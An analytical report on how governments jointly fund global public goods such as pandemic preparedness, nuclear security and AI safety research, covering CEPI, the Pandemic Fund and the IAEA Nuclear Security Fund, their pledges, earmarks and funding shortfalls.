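# International pooled funding for global catastrophic risks and AI safety

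## What is pooled international funding?

Pooled international funding is money that several governments, sometimes with foundations or companies, hold in one account or award through a joint decision process for a shared purpose. Standing funds of this kind include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research; the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, which pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries; and the Nuclear Security Fund at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which pays for work that keeps nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists.

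Research on making advanced AI safe has almost nothing comparable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of the jobs international bodies might do for AI and the bodies already doing them. It lists bodies that build consensus about risks and set standards, but none that conduct or support AI safety research. Joint efforts have begun since then, but they are small.

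A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously harm much of the world, on the scale of many millions of deaths or the breakdown of systems that whole societies depend on. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and advanced AI belong in one discussion because each carries such a risk. Writers on the subject set different numerical thresholds for what counts as a global catastrophe.

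AI safety research studies how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), evaluation (measuring what it can do and tends to do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and safeguards against misuse. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Several, including the British one, began as "AI safety institutes". An institute normally spends one government's money, so it is not a pooled fund, though several institutes could pay into one.

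### Why paying together is hard

Much of what these funds try to provide is a global public good, a benefit that reaches all countries whether or not they paid for it, and that one country can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Ocean fish are not a global public good, because each fish one fleet catches is no longer available to the others. A satellite network isn't one either, because its operator can shut out anyone who doesn't pay.

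Once a disease is eradicated, nobody can stop countries that gave nothing to the campaign from benefiting. Each finance ministry can therefore reason that the campaign will succeed or fail regardless of its own modest contribution, and keep the money. If enough ministries free-ride in this way, the campaign runs short, and all of them are worse off than if all had paid. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same problem in AI safety, since a company or country that invests in it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

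This argument does not always hold. A country may be so large, or stand to lose so much, that paying for the whole good alone is still worthwhile. Safety knowledge is also a public good only if someone publishes it. Some safety work makes AI systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, which gives governments a reason to keep it to themselves.

### Four ways to pay

Governments have four main ways of paying jointly for such goods. They differ mostly in how tightly they bind the payer.

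**Assessed contributions** are payments that members of an organisation owe under its rules, which makes them the form of pooled funding closest to a tax. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Financing the UN Development System* (2025) likens them to a membership fee. The UN sets each member's share of its regular budget according to gross national income, adjusted for debt and low income per head. The General Assembly normally revises this scale every three years, and the current one runs from 2025 to 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. The IAEA bases its scale of dues on the same principles, under an article of its Statute reprinted by CustomsMobile, a reference site for US trade law.

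Members decide together how much to raise. At the IAEA, each member has one vote and certain financial decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a state can owe money for a budget it opposed. It can escape the dues only by leaving the organisation. Even then, it owes its share for the year it withdraws, according to the Statute as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette.

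Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, as the UN summarises it, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the total contributions due from it for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. The IAEA has the same two-year rule. In February 2026, nine countries had no vote in the General Assembly (Report, *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

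A large debtor can keep its vote under this rule for quite a while. The United States paid nothing into the UN regular budget in 2025, according to the Better World Campaign, an American advocacy group. It kept its vote because it owed more than one year's dues but not quite two at the end of September 2025, as casquebleu calculated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*. By 30 April 2026 it owed the regular budget $2.04 billion, while all members' dues for that year totaled $3.3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

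The UN's rules make the damage worse by requiring it to credit unspent money back to its members, even when the money went unspent only because it never arrived. Members then owe less the following year, so the next budget starts with less cash. In May 2026 Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, warned that in 2027 this rule would require the UN to credit members with about $1.3 billion it had never collected, across the regular budget and peacekeeping.

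In a **voluntary trust fund**, a host organisation holds money that governments choose to give for an agreed purpose, as the IAEA does with the Nuclear Security Fund. Across the UN, voluntary contributions long ago overtook assessed contributions (dues). They made up 68.4% of UN income in 2024, while assessed contributions made up about a fifth, according to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*.

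The shift is partly about control, because a donor that sets its own terms doesn't need to win a vote in the UN General Assembly. According to The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024), Western governments stopped letting the UN's regular budgets grow in the 1980s, partly because newly independent states had gained a comfortable majority in the Assembly.

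Who decides how to spend a trust fund therefore depends on the initial agreement. In ordinary World Bank trust funds, the donors and the Bank agree on the terms before the money arrives, and if they have fixed the activities in advance, there may be no governing body. A donor leaves by letting its agreement expire and not signing another. The programme shrinks, but the donor keeps its seat and vote in the host organisation. Many programmes can shrink quickly and at the same time. Contributions to multilateral organisations of all kinds fell by 15% in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*.

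**Funds hosted by a development bank** have a board that decides how to spend donors' money. The World Bank calls them "financial intermediary funds", and its *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) counts 26, including the Pandemic Fund. Governments contribute grants, which the Bank holds and invests as trustee. Development banks and UN agencies develop projects with the countries that would receive them, the fund's board approves or rejects each project, and the Bank transfers money on the board's instruction. The Bank has no say in the board's decisions, although it often carries out some of the projects.

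Recipients can have substantial voting power on such a board. *The Pandemic Fund*, an online profile of the organisation, lists 21 voting seats on its board: nine for contributing countries, nine for countries that could receive money, two for civil society and one for philanthropic foundations. Giving is voluntary, so a contributor can leave between funding rounds. Within a round, a legally binding agreement fixes the amounts and dates of its payments. If it misses a date, the Bank records the instalment as past due, and the fund has to manage without the money until it arrives.

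**Parallel funding** requires the least from a government. Several states announce a common call for research proposals and rank the applications together. Each state then pays its own researchers. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, part of a European guide to joint research programmes, calls this a "virtual common pot". The Belmont Forum, a partnership of agencies that fund research on environmental change, works this way. In a team from the United States, South Africa and Japan, each member gets money from institutions in their own country.

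National funders make the formally binding decisions in parallel funding, as ERA-LEARN's *Funding of Projects* explains, so it counts as pooled only in a loose sense. Funders can also leave easily, since Belmont Forum members, for example, choose call by call whether to take part. The Belmont Forum (2019) welcomed applicants from non-participating countries but required them to bring their own money.

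Separate national budgets can also lower the quality of the projects funded. VoxEU's *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* gives an example in which several countries' budgets add up to eight grants and each partner in a project needs one. The best proposal has two partners from country B and one from country A. The second-best joins B with country C. If all eight grants were in a single account, the top three projects would go ahead. With separate national budgets, the best project uses up both of B's grants, so the second-best gets nothing. A true common account avoids this, but each government has to accept that its taxpayers may be paying for researchers in other countries.

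### One invented gift

Press reports can give several figures for the same government gift, and all of them can be correct. Suppose a country called Norland offers $30 million over three years to an imaginary international fund for AI safety research.

Norland wants $20 million of this to go only to interpretability, a condition known as earmarking. If the fund's board later receives an excellent proposal on evaluation, it can spend no more than $10 million of Norland's money on it. Earmarks vary in strictness. If Norland had asked only that the fund spend the money on AI safety research of any kind, the board could have moved it to the best proposals. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation sees more promise in loose conditions like this than in money tied to single projects.

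Norland's prime minister announces the $30 million at a summit. At this point it is a pledge, which the glossary in the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* defines as no more than an "expression of interest" in contributing. Norland then signs an agreement to pay $10 million a year, subject to its parliament's approval. Parliament approves two years and refuses the third. So after the first payment Norland has pledged $30 million, owes or has paid $20 million, and has handed over $10 million. (Usage is not uniform. A "negotiated pledge", which the World Bank has used to raise money for its arm that lends to the poorest countries, is a legally binding agreement.)

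As the three years end, the fund holds a replenishment, a fundraising round in which donors pledge for the next several years. Norland promises another $15 million. A newspaper could now truthfully report that Norland has pledged $45 million to AI safety, although the fund has received $20 million.

The new promise consists of $10 million in cash plus time on Norland's national supercomputer. Norland values this in-kind contribution at $5 million. Researchers can use the computer time to run experiments but not to pay salaries or rent. Its value to them depends on whether they needed that much computing and whether Norland priced it fairly.

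In-kind support is already prominent in AI, though the recent examples come from companies supporting work in one country, not from an international pool. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British academic laboratories computing worth $50 million a year for five years (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, 2026). The same month the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). If the companies give the full amount, two thirds of the £300 million total will not be cash.

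### What the money buys

Funds with similar names can pay for different things. Some pay for new knowledge, such as a new vaccine or a method for detecting that an AI system is concealing what it can do. Once published, this knowledge is available to everyone, which makes it the purest public good a fund can buy and the easiest to free-ride on. CEPI mainly funds this kind of work. For AI, Ho and colleagues sketched an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They worried that companies might not grant the access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where those researchers might do more good.

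Other funds buy capacity, meaning skills, equipment and institutions in countries that lack them. The Pandemic Fund's purpose, according to its *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), is to build health systems and strengthen countries' ability to prevent and respond to outbreaks. A new diagnostic laboratory first helps its host country, and also helps other countries when it catches an outbreak early. Donors can see where the money went, and recipients have a reason to lobby for more. The equivalent in AI would be training courses, computers and advice for governments with few AI specialists. These may be well worth funding, but they add little to knowledge of how to make advanced systems safe.

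Inspection and testing are a third kind of work that pooled funding can pay for. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they need the legal right to enter sites as much as money for salaries and instruments. Political interest in a similar system for AI has grown. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could have a large budget and fund no research, but its inspectors would still depend on researchers for tests that a capable system cannot fool.

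## How do CEPI and the Pandemic Fund raise and spend money?

CEPI and the Pandemic Fund both aim to make the next epidemic less deadly, and both depend on voluntary contributions. CEPI pools money for research, so it is the closest working model for a pooled AI safety research fund. The Pandemic Fund is a better guide to how a capacity-building fund for AI might work.

### Who runs CEPI

The governments of Norway and India founded CEPI at Davos in 2017, together with the Gates Foundation, the World Economic Forum and Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. CEPI says more than 30 national governments and the European Commission have since paid in. CEPI is a non-profit association under Norwegian law, with its head office in Oslo. No parliament had to ratify a treaty to create it, and foundations could join as investors alongside states.

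CEPI's board has twelve voting members, of whom four represent investors and eight are independent members with backgrounds in fields such as vaccine science, industry and finance. A separate investors' council must approve any single award above $100 million. For smaller awards, investors are a minority of those who decide how to spend the money. Finance ministries that contribute must therefore give up a lot of control, but in return CEPI can fund the best proposal wherever the researchers work, which governments paying from separate national budgets often cannot do.

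### From a call for proposals to a vaccine

CEPI usually begins by publishing a call for proposals that names a disease or technology and the kind of work it will pay for. Companies, universities and public institutes apply, often jointly. Outside scientists assess the applications, and CEPI's staff check whether the applicants could make the product. CEPI and the winner then negotiate a contract that divides the work into stages. If the results of one stage are poor, CEPI can decline to pay for the next, so its announcements nearly always describe an award as "up to" some amount.

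In August 2026, for example, CEPI awarded up to $16.5 million to Minapharm, an Egyptian drug company, for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus. The money covers laboratory and animal studies, then a small first trial in people, probably in Africa, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). The vaccine, designed by a Berlin subsidiary of Minapharm, was the fifth Bundibugyo candidate CEPI had backed during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The candidates use different technologies because nobody can tell this early which will work.

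CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reported that by 13 September the epidemic had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and that no licensed vaccine existed. That month CEPI added $3.9 million for three projects to forecast the spread of the virus, partly so that researchers can run vaccine trials in the right places. Because CEPI is a standing pool, with money, staff and research partners in place before the outbreak, it could commit funds within days of the declaration of an international emergency.

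The Bundibugyo contracts are too recent to judge, but an older one, for a vaccine against chikungunya, has produced a result. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, and the pain can last for months. In July 2019 CEPI awarded Valneva, a French company, up to $23.4 million for late-stage development of a single-dose vaccine, with support from the European Union's research budget. Chikungunya outbreaks are too unpredictable for an ordinary trial, in which researchers wait to see who falls ill, so Valneva measured whether the vaccine produced enough antibodies for regulators to consider protection likely. It did in nearly 99% of the volunteers tested. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine in November 2023, making it the first chikungunya vaccine approved anywhere.

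Valneva also worked with Instituto Butantan, a public vaccine producer in São Paulo, to supply poorer countries. Brazil's regulator approved the vaccine in April 2025. Four months later, the American regulator suspended the vaccine's US licence after reports of serious side effects, which became known only after many more people had received it.

The arrangement with Butantan reflects the access conditions that CEPI attaches to its awards. CEPI's policy is for vaccines to go first to the people an outbreak threatens, whether or not they can pay. Developers normally keep their patents in exchange for commitments on supply and price. If a developer abandons a project, CEPI can usually bring in another company to continue it. It is hard for an outsider to judge how strong these terms are in practice. Ravelo (2022), in *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*, reported that civil-society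 groups worried about the secrecy of CEPI's deals and whether people would be able to get the vaccines.

### Who pays for CEPI

CEPI's overview of its investors, dated 29 April 2026, lists $4.33 billion in contributions since 2017, of which $3.74 billion is public money. Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway and Japan together account for about 65% of the public money (some $2.4 billion), and the United States accounts for about 6% (roughly $220 million).

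American advocates had hoped for much more. In 2022 Congress approved an extra $100 million for CEPI, and Jenny Blair of PATH, a global health organisation, suggested to Ravelo that this could become the new benchmark for annual American funding. If it had, the United States would have given at least $400 million by 2026.

CEPI is less secure than its long list of donors makes it look, because it relies heavily on a few of them. The four largest have given an average of about $600 million each. If one of them had given half as much, CEPI would have lost more than the United States has given in total.

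### The 2027–2031 round

CEPI plans and raises money in five-year cycles. In February 2026, it opened fundraising for its third cycle, a $3.6 billion plan. It said $1.1 billion was already "secured and committed" and asked for the other $2.5 billion. CEPI aims to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The plan includes securing access to factories that can make one to two billion doses.

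Two months later, the April overview listed only $108 million in new contributions for the period. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that the $1.1 billion consists of money carried over from earlier Gates and Wellcome funding for existing vaccine programmes, plus early pledges from Germany. The two figures are compatible because the carried-over money came from contributions to earlier cycles, and listing it again as new would count it twice. CEPI can still spend that money after 2026, but it is poor evidence that donors want to pay for the new plan.

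CEPI announced further pledges in May, with €73.7 million from the EU and $12 million from Singapore (CEPI, 2026). The EU's money covers 2026 and 2027 at the existing annual rate, so about half of it belongs to the old cycle. In September Norway pledged 1 billion kroner ($106 million) and the United Kingdom up to £100 million ($134 million), according to CEPI (2026). Ethiopia also pledged, but its share must be small because the Norwegian and British sums already add up to the announced total of $240 million. These appear to be the latest pledges as of early December 2026.

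The new contributions total between $330 million and $400 million, or 13% to 16% of the $2.5 billion. The range is wide because the April overview already listed $26.8 million from the United Kingdom, which may be part of the £100 million, and because the EU's money spans two cycles. The total is smaller still if the April list includes the early German pledges, which CEPI had already counted in the $1.1 billion.

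The previous round also fell short. At its pledging summit in March 2022, CEPI had raised just over $1.5 billion against a target of $3.5 billion, as Ravelo reported. On the headline figures, the new round has reached nearly the same share of its target, but the two rounds differ in how much of the money is new.

| | 2022–2026 round, as of March 2022 | 2027–2031 round, as of early December 2026 |
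|---|---|---|
| Target | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total counted towards it | Just over $1.5 billion | About $1.4–1.5 billion |
| Carried over from earlier funding | $236 million | $1.1 billion, less the early German pledges |
| New pledges | About $1.3 billion | About $330–400 million, plus any German pledges not already in that sum |

Some of CEPI's most reliable donors have also pledged less. The United Kingdom pledged £160 million in 2022 and at most £100 million this time. Singapore's pledge fell from $15 million to $12 million, while Norway's stayed roughly level in dollars. Japan pledged $300 million in 2022, but the total in the April overview is too small to include a similar pledge, and Japan does not appear in the May or September announcements.

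The comparison is a little unfair to the new round, which has not held its equivalent of the 2022 summit. That summit took place more than two months into the five-year cycle it was meant to fund. Several governments had pledged for only part of the cycle, and Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, hoped they would extend their pledges. He called the money raised at the summit a "partial down payment". Some donors may again be waiting for their own budget cycles.

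Even so, two rounds in a row suggest that pooled research money is hard to raise. Hatchett told Ravelo that donors to research, unlike those that pay for medicines, don't know what they are buying or what the outcome will be. The chikungunya vaccine, for example, was approved and then suspended in its first market. Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, a campaign group, gave a political explanation. Community and civil-society groups help the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raise money, but CEPI has few such groups and also has to ask for money to prepare for diseases that have not yet appeared.

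Both explanations would apply at least as strongly to AI safety research. A visible disaster would not necessarily fix the funding shortfall. CEPI collected its September pledges during the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, and they covered about a tenth of what it was asking for.

### How the Pandemic Fund spends its money

The Pandemic Fund began in 2022 at the request of the G20 group of large economies, after COVID-19 showed how many countries lacked basic means of detecting an outbreak. Devex's *World Bank approves creation of ambitious pandemic preparedness fund* reported that donors had pledged just over $1.1 billion, including $450 million from the United States, when the World Bank approved the fund. The Bank and the World Health Organization estimated the need at $10.5 billion a year. Pledges had reached $1.4 billion by the formal launch, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness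 fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. China was among the founding contributors.

The fund calls the recipient governments on its board "co-investors" because it expects them to put in their own money. A government applies together with one or more implementing agencies, such as UNICEF or a development bank, and any grant goes to those agencies. Each agency first signs a standing contract with the World Bank, the fund's trustee, based on the Bank's template, the *Financial Procedures Agreement*. The trustee therefore deals with a few organisations whose accounting it knows, rather than dozens of health ministries.

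The board awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in the third round, on 12 February 2026, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). Fourteen are in single countries. The others cover groups of countries or go through regional bodies such as Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, which received $40 million. South Sudan's project received $21.6 million and will involve UNICEF, the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO is involved in 17 of the 20 projects because many new human diseases come from animals, so the fund also pays for veterinary surveillance. The World Bank, which is also the fund's trustee, is an implementing agency in 12.

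Malawi and Mexico each received exactly $25 million, although Mexico is far richer and has about six times as many people. Bangladesh received the same amount, and no single country received more, which suggests that a ceiling on grants shaped the awards as much as need did. The board seems to see this as a problem. According to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), it has adopted a new tool for directing money to the countries most at risk of outbreaks.

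Over three rounds, the Pandemic Fund's board has awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects. Applicants requested more than six times the money available. These requests don't measure need, because a country loses little by applying and has every reason to ask for the maximum, but they do show that the fund has a constituency. Dozens of governments want its money enough to apply, and their representatives hold nearly half the votes on its board. CEPI's recipients are mostly companies and laboratories, which have much less influence with foreign ministers.

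The Pandemic Fund's early results look encouraging but are hard to interpret. Projects from its first two rounds had trained more than 140,000 health workers by June 2025. The fund also tracks outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which means detecting an outbreak within seven days, reporting it within one more and completing the first response within another seven. Of 31 outbreaks, 52% met the target, compared with 14% in the previous progress report. But the earlier report covered only a handful of outbreaks. The figures also come from the projects themselves and exclude outbreaks that nobody detected.

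### How much has the Pandemic Fund raised?

The Pandemic Fund has published two different totals for donor commitments. Its home page listed "over US$2.1 billion" in December 2025, and three months later its board gave the total as nearly $3 billion.

Old web pages may explain some of the gap. The Pandemic Fund was already giving the $2.1 billion figure in June 2025, and an older World Bank page has totals of $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion in neighbouring sentences. New donors do not explain the gap, because the home page and the board's count both had 28 contributors.

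Most of the gap probably comes from loose use of the word "committed". A Pandemic Fund factsheet last updated in June 2026 gives the same figures, 28 contributors and "nearly US$3 billion", but describes the money as "pledged". In its accounts as trustee, the World Bank (2024) counts a pledge as a contribution only once the donor has signed an agreement. Most likely, donors have promised nearly $3 billion and signed agreements for somewhat more than $2.1 billion.

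After $1.4 billion in grants, a total of $2.1 billion would leave the fund enough for one more round the size of its third, with a little left over, while a total of nearly $3 billion would leave enough for about three more.

### Do the grants "mobilise" $10 billion?

The Pandemic Fund's board wrote in March 2026 that $1.4 billion in grants had mobilised a further $10.1 billion. Of this, $6.1 billion is co-financing from international partners, such as development banks, and $4.0 billion is co-investment from the recipient countries' own budgets. The June factsheet describes this money as "unlocked" by the grants, at a ratio of more than seven dollars for every grant dollar.

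"Mobilise" and "unlock" imply that the grants caused the other spending. Testing that would require knowing what the partners and governments would have spent without the grants. Suppose a country is about to borrow $40 million from a development bank to improve its laboratories, then wins a $20 million grant for the same work and lists the loan as co-financing. The grant appears to have mobilised two dollars for every grant dollar, although the country would have taken the loan anyway. If the finance ministry also adds $5 million because of the grant, the grant has actually mobilised 25 cents per dollar.

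The $10.1 billion probably includes a lot of money of the first kind. When the fund announced its third-round grants, it said in the same brief that they were mobilising over $4 billion, though no agency could yet have spent any of the grant money. The $4 billion is therefore what applicants and their partners planned to spend alongside the grants, and some of it may never arrive. Applicants also know that the fund wants co-investment, so they have an incentive to include every budget line that plausibly qualifies. The board also wrote that it was looking for ways to help countries integrate "existing external funding flows", including those from development banks. Coordinating these flows may be sensible, since scattered projects waste money, but it doesn't raise new money.

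The first two rounds provided $885 million in grants alongside about $6.1 billion in reported funding from other sources, or just under seven dollars for each dollar granted. In the third round the ratio rose to about eight, which is also odd, because aid budgets had been shrinking and the board itself said governments were short of money. The fund may have become better at attracting partners, but it is at least as likely that applicants have learned to find more contributions to count.

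The grants may still have had some effect. A grant can make a loan more attractive or give a health minister an argument to use with the finance minister, and the Pandemic Fund (2023) listed encouraging countries to invest more among its purposes from the start. The $10.1 billion is better read as the planned size of the programmes around the grants, and as an upper limit on what the grants caused.

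The Pandemic Fund's founding framework contains a promise of additional money for pandemic preparedness, including from philanthropies. But a government can appear to keep that promise by moving $50 million from another health programme into the fund, which raises the fund's total without increasing overall health spending.

The Pandemic Fund is unusually well placed to test its claim about co-financing. Requests were six times its resources, so it must have turned down many good applications. It could compare how preparedness spending changed in countries that narrowly won a grant and in countries that narrowly missed one. If the grants really bring in seven times their value, spending should have risen much more in the countries that won.

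## How does the IAEA pay for nuclear security?

The IAEA pays for nuclear security with both compulsory dues from its members and voluntary contributions, whereas no one is required to contribute to CEPI or the Pandemic Fund. This makes it possible to compare the two ways of raising money within one organisation. Both sources are currently in some trouble.

### Two streams of money

Dues finance the IAEA's regular budget and come to about €439 million for 2026, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The largest payer has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. The 21 lowest-paying countries each have a base rate of 0.001%, or roughly €4,400 a year.

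Little of this money goes to nuclear security. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €42.8 million a year to nuclear security and nuclear safety (preventing accidents) combined, about a tenth of the operating budget. Verification, which includes weapons inspections, gets four times as much.

The second stream is the voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. The IAEA's board set it up in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks, to support the agency's first Nuclear Security Plan, according to a handbook by AMUN (2025), which runs model UN conferences. Money from outside the regular budget now pays for most of the agency's work on nuclear safety and security. The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) put spending on this work from all sources at €138 million, of which the regular budget supplied about €40 million. The two figures follow different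 accounting rules, so the comparison is approximate. The Nuclear Security Fund spent €33 million in 2024.

### What the fund buys

The fund mostly pays for practical help to governments, with the regular budget covering some of the cost. In a peer review, for example, foreign specialists visit a country's nuclear sites and advise on protecting them from theft and sabotage. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) lists six such missions in 2024, to Congo, Japan, Romania, Rwanda, the United States and Zimbabwe. The agency also lends equipment and trains staff, many of them at a centre near Vienna that opened in October 2023. It helps countries remove radioactive sources that hospitals and factories no longer use, a growing problem because owners stop thinking old sources are worth looking after. In the year to June 2025, it helped 13 countries draft nuclear security laws and regulations,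 according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

Each state remains entirely responsible for protecting nuclear material. Weapons inspections depend mainly on dues, not on the fund. The agency coordinates some research, including a project approved in 2025 on the computer security of AI used in nuclear technology. But the fund mostly pays for capacity, so it resembles the Pandemic Fund more than CEPI.

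### How much money does the fund have?

There are at least four reasonable measures of the fund's size in 2024. Its budget allotment, the money set aside for projects, was €28 million. It spent €33 million and had a year-end reserve of €67 million. Contributions were probably about €43 million, since the IAEA reports that €3.9 million in flexible gifts made up 9% of them.

Suppose Norland, the invented donor from earlier, gives the fund €9 million for three years of training courses. The IAEA might allot the full €9 million in the first year but spend only €3 million, leaving €6 million in the reserve. The revenue in its audited accounts could differ from both the allotment and the spending, because under accounting rules the agency sometimes can't record a gift as revenue until it has completed the work and reported on it.

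Because of these differences, IAEA documents can support opposite conclusions about whether donor support for the fund rose or fell in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the allotment fell by €20 million and revenue from contributions to the fund fell by €4.2 million. But the same calculation from flexible gifts puts 2023 contributions at only about €25 million, which would mean that contributions rose sharply in 2024.

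The allotment has been especially erratic. It was €28 million in 2019, more than tripled the next year, then fell by three quarters. The spending amounts below are approximate because the IAEA reports each later year's spending as a percentage of the allotment.

| Year | Allotment | Spending as a share of allotment | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €94 million | 16% | About €15 million |
| 2021 | €23 million | 107% | About €25 million |
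| 2022 | €20 million | 135% | About €27 million |
| 2023 | €48 million | 67% | About €32 million |
| 2024 | €28 million | 116% | €33 million |

Spending rose every year, while the allotment fluctuated. The pandemic stopped many in-person events in 2020, and the agency spent much of that year's money later. The reserve therefore smooths out irregular gifts. It now equals about two years of spending, so the fund looks financially secure on these figures alone.

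### Money the agency cannot move

Yet in January 2025 the IAEA had a list of nuclear security projects that it could not pay for. Its members had identified the work as a priority, and the agency had already asked donors for the money. It could not use existing contributions because of donors' conditions. It could not use the reserve either, because it has to spend that money according to the same agreements.

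In March 2026, responding to that year's Nuclear Security Review, the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that some parts of the programme still had a "significant funding shortfall" and called on other donors to give more. More money would help only if donors attached the right conditions to it, or none.

A Canadian grant record shows what an earmark looks like in practice. Global Affairs Canada's *Protecting nuclear materials and facilities and deterring cyberattacks* describes an agreement to give the Nuclear Security Fund C$4.65 million between March 2026 and July 2028. The money is for three activities:

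- at least six meetings of a working group on the security of small modular reactors
- an international conference on transporting nuclear and radioactive material
- an international conference on computer security

If the agency learned of a badly guarded radioactive source in the meantime, it could not use this money to remove the source without first asking Canada.

Earmarks like this aren't necessarily harmful. The IAEA had planned both conferences before Canada signed the agreement, so the grant may have freed other money that would have paid for them. But freed money is useful only if the agency can spend it on something else, which will often be impossible when donors have restricted 91% of contributions.

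Donors tie their gifts to specific projects because the results are easier to show at home. A Canadian minister can show Parliament a conference that Canadian money paid for more easily than a share of the agency's general programme. The IAEA has persuaded some donors to loosen their conditions, and flexible gifts nearly doubled from €2 million in 2023 to €3.9 million in 2024. Their share of the total rose only from 8% to 9%, because tied gifts seem to have grown almost as fast.

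The arrangement also weakens joint decision-making. IAEA members discuss a four-year Nuclear Security Plan, and the board approves it. The IAEA consulted members on the 2026–2029 plan and intended to submit it to the board in September 2025. After the board approves a plan, each donor chooses which parts to pay for. The Pandemic Fund's board, by contrast, decides on projects after the money has gone into a common account. The Nuclear Security Fund is pooled in that one organisation holds the money, but contributors make many of the important decisions separately.

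### A long list of donors

The fund had 38 donors in 2024, up from 35 the year before, but its support is narrower than that total suggests because 16 of them were not governments. Until recently, most contributions from non-government donors were pledges from organisations using exhibition space at IAEA conferences. These pledges are not a major source of funding for nuclear security, though some non-government donors have since promised equipment for the training centre, which is more useful.

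The other 22 donors were the European Union and 21 of the IAEA's roughly 180 member countries. Over the longer period from 2020 to 2024, 25 countries contributed, including China and Russia. Nearly all other countries benefit from safer nuclear material without contributing to the fund, though all members pay something towards nuclear security through their dues.

The IAEA does not appear to publish how much of the fund comes from each of its largest donors. Its *Contributions* page names the government donors but gives only a range for their financial contributions, from a few thousand euros to over €11 million. American budget documents don't show the US share either. A spending record in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* has a single line of $95 million for the IAEA, with no separate figure for nuclear security. Most of that money must be for other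 work, because it is far more than the whole fund spends in a year.

The EU is one of the few donors whose total contribution is public. It has given nearly €67 million to the agency's nuclear security work since 2003, or about €3 million a year. Its latest contribution is €7.2 million for 2024–2027. Per year, that is roughly 5–7% of the fund's 2024 spending, depending on how many years the money covers. The EU calls itself and its member states major contributors.

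The jump in 2020 suggests that the total depends heavily on a few large gifts, because two dozen governments giving modest, steady amounts would be unlikely to triple the allotment and then cut it by three quarters. But several multi-year agreements starting together could also produce this pattern. Without amounts for each donor, outsiders can't tell how much the fund would suffer if it lost its largest contributor. CEPI, by contrast, publishes figures that show how heavily it relies on its four largest donors.

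### The compulsory dues arrive late

Compulsory dues would require every member to pay and prevent members from earmarking their share for a particular conference, but they don't guarantee enough cash. The IAEA already has compulsory dues, and it nearly ran out of cash in 2026.

After a shortage of cash in 2023, members paid 97% of their 2024 dues by the end of 2024. Unpaid dues from all years then stood at €48.8 million, or 11.5% of the 2024 total. A year later they had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, an increase that the EU (2026) called "unprecedented". By June 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was warning that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to the EU's statement to the agency's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), more than half the members had not paid, including some of those with the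 largest dues.

Which countries had not paid matters much more than how many. The 21 smallest payers together owe less for a year than the United States owes for a day. The United States and China account for about 45% of the annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads. The column described the crisis as ongoing.

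China seems to have started paying late fairly recently, or to pay months rather than years late, since the agency's accounts list no regular-budget debt for China at the end of 2024. Late payment can still do serious damage, because the agency has to pay its staff every month. Carlson and Tilemann note that it may have to reschedule or drop planned work.

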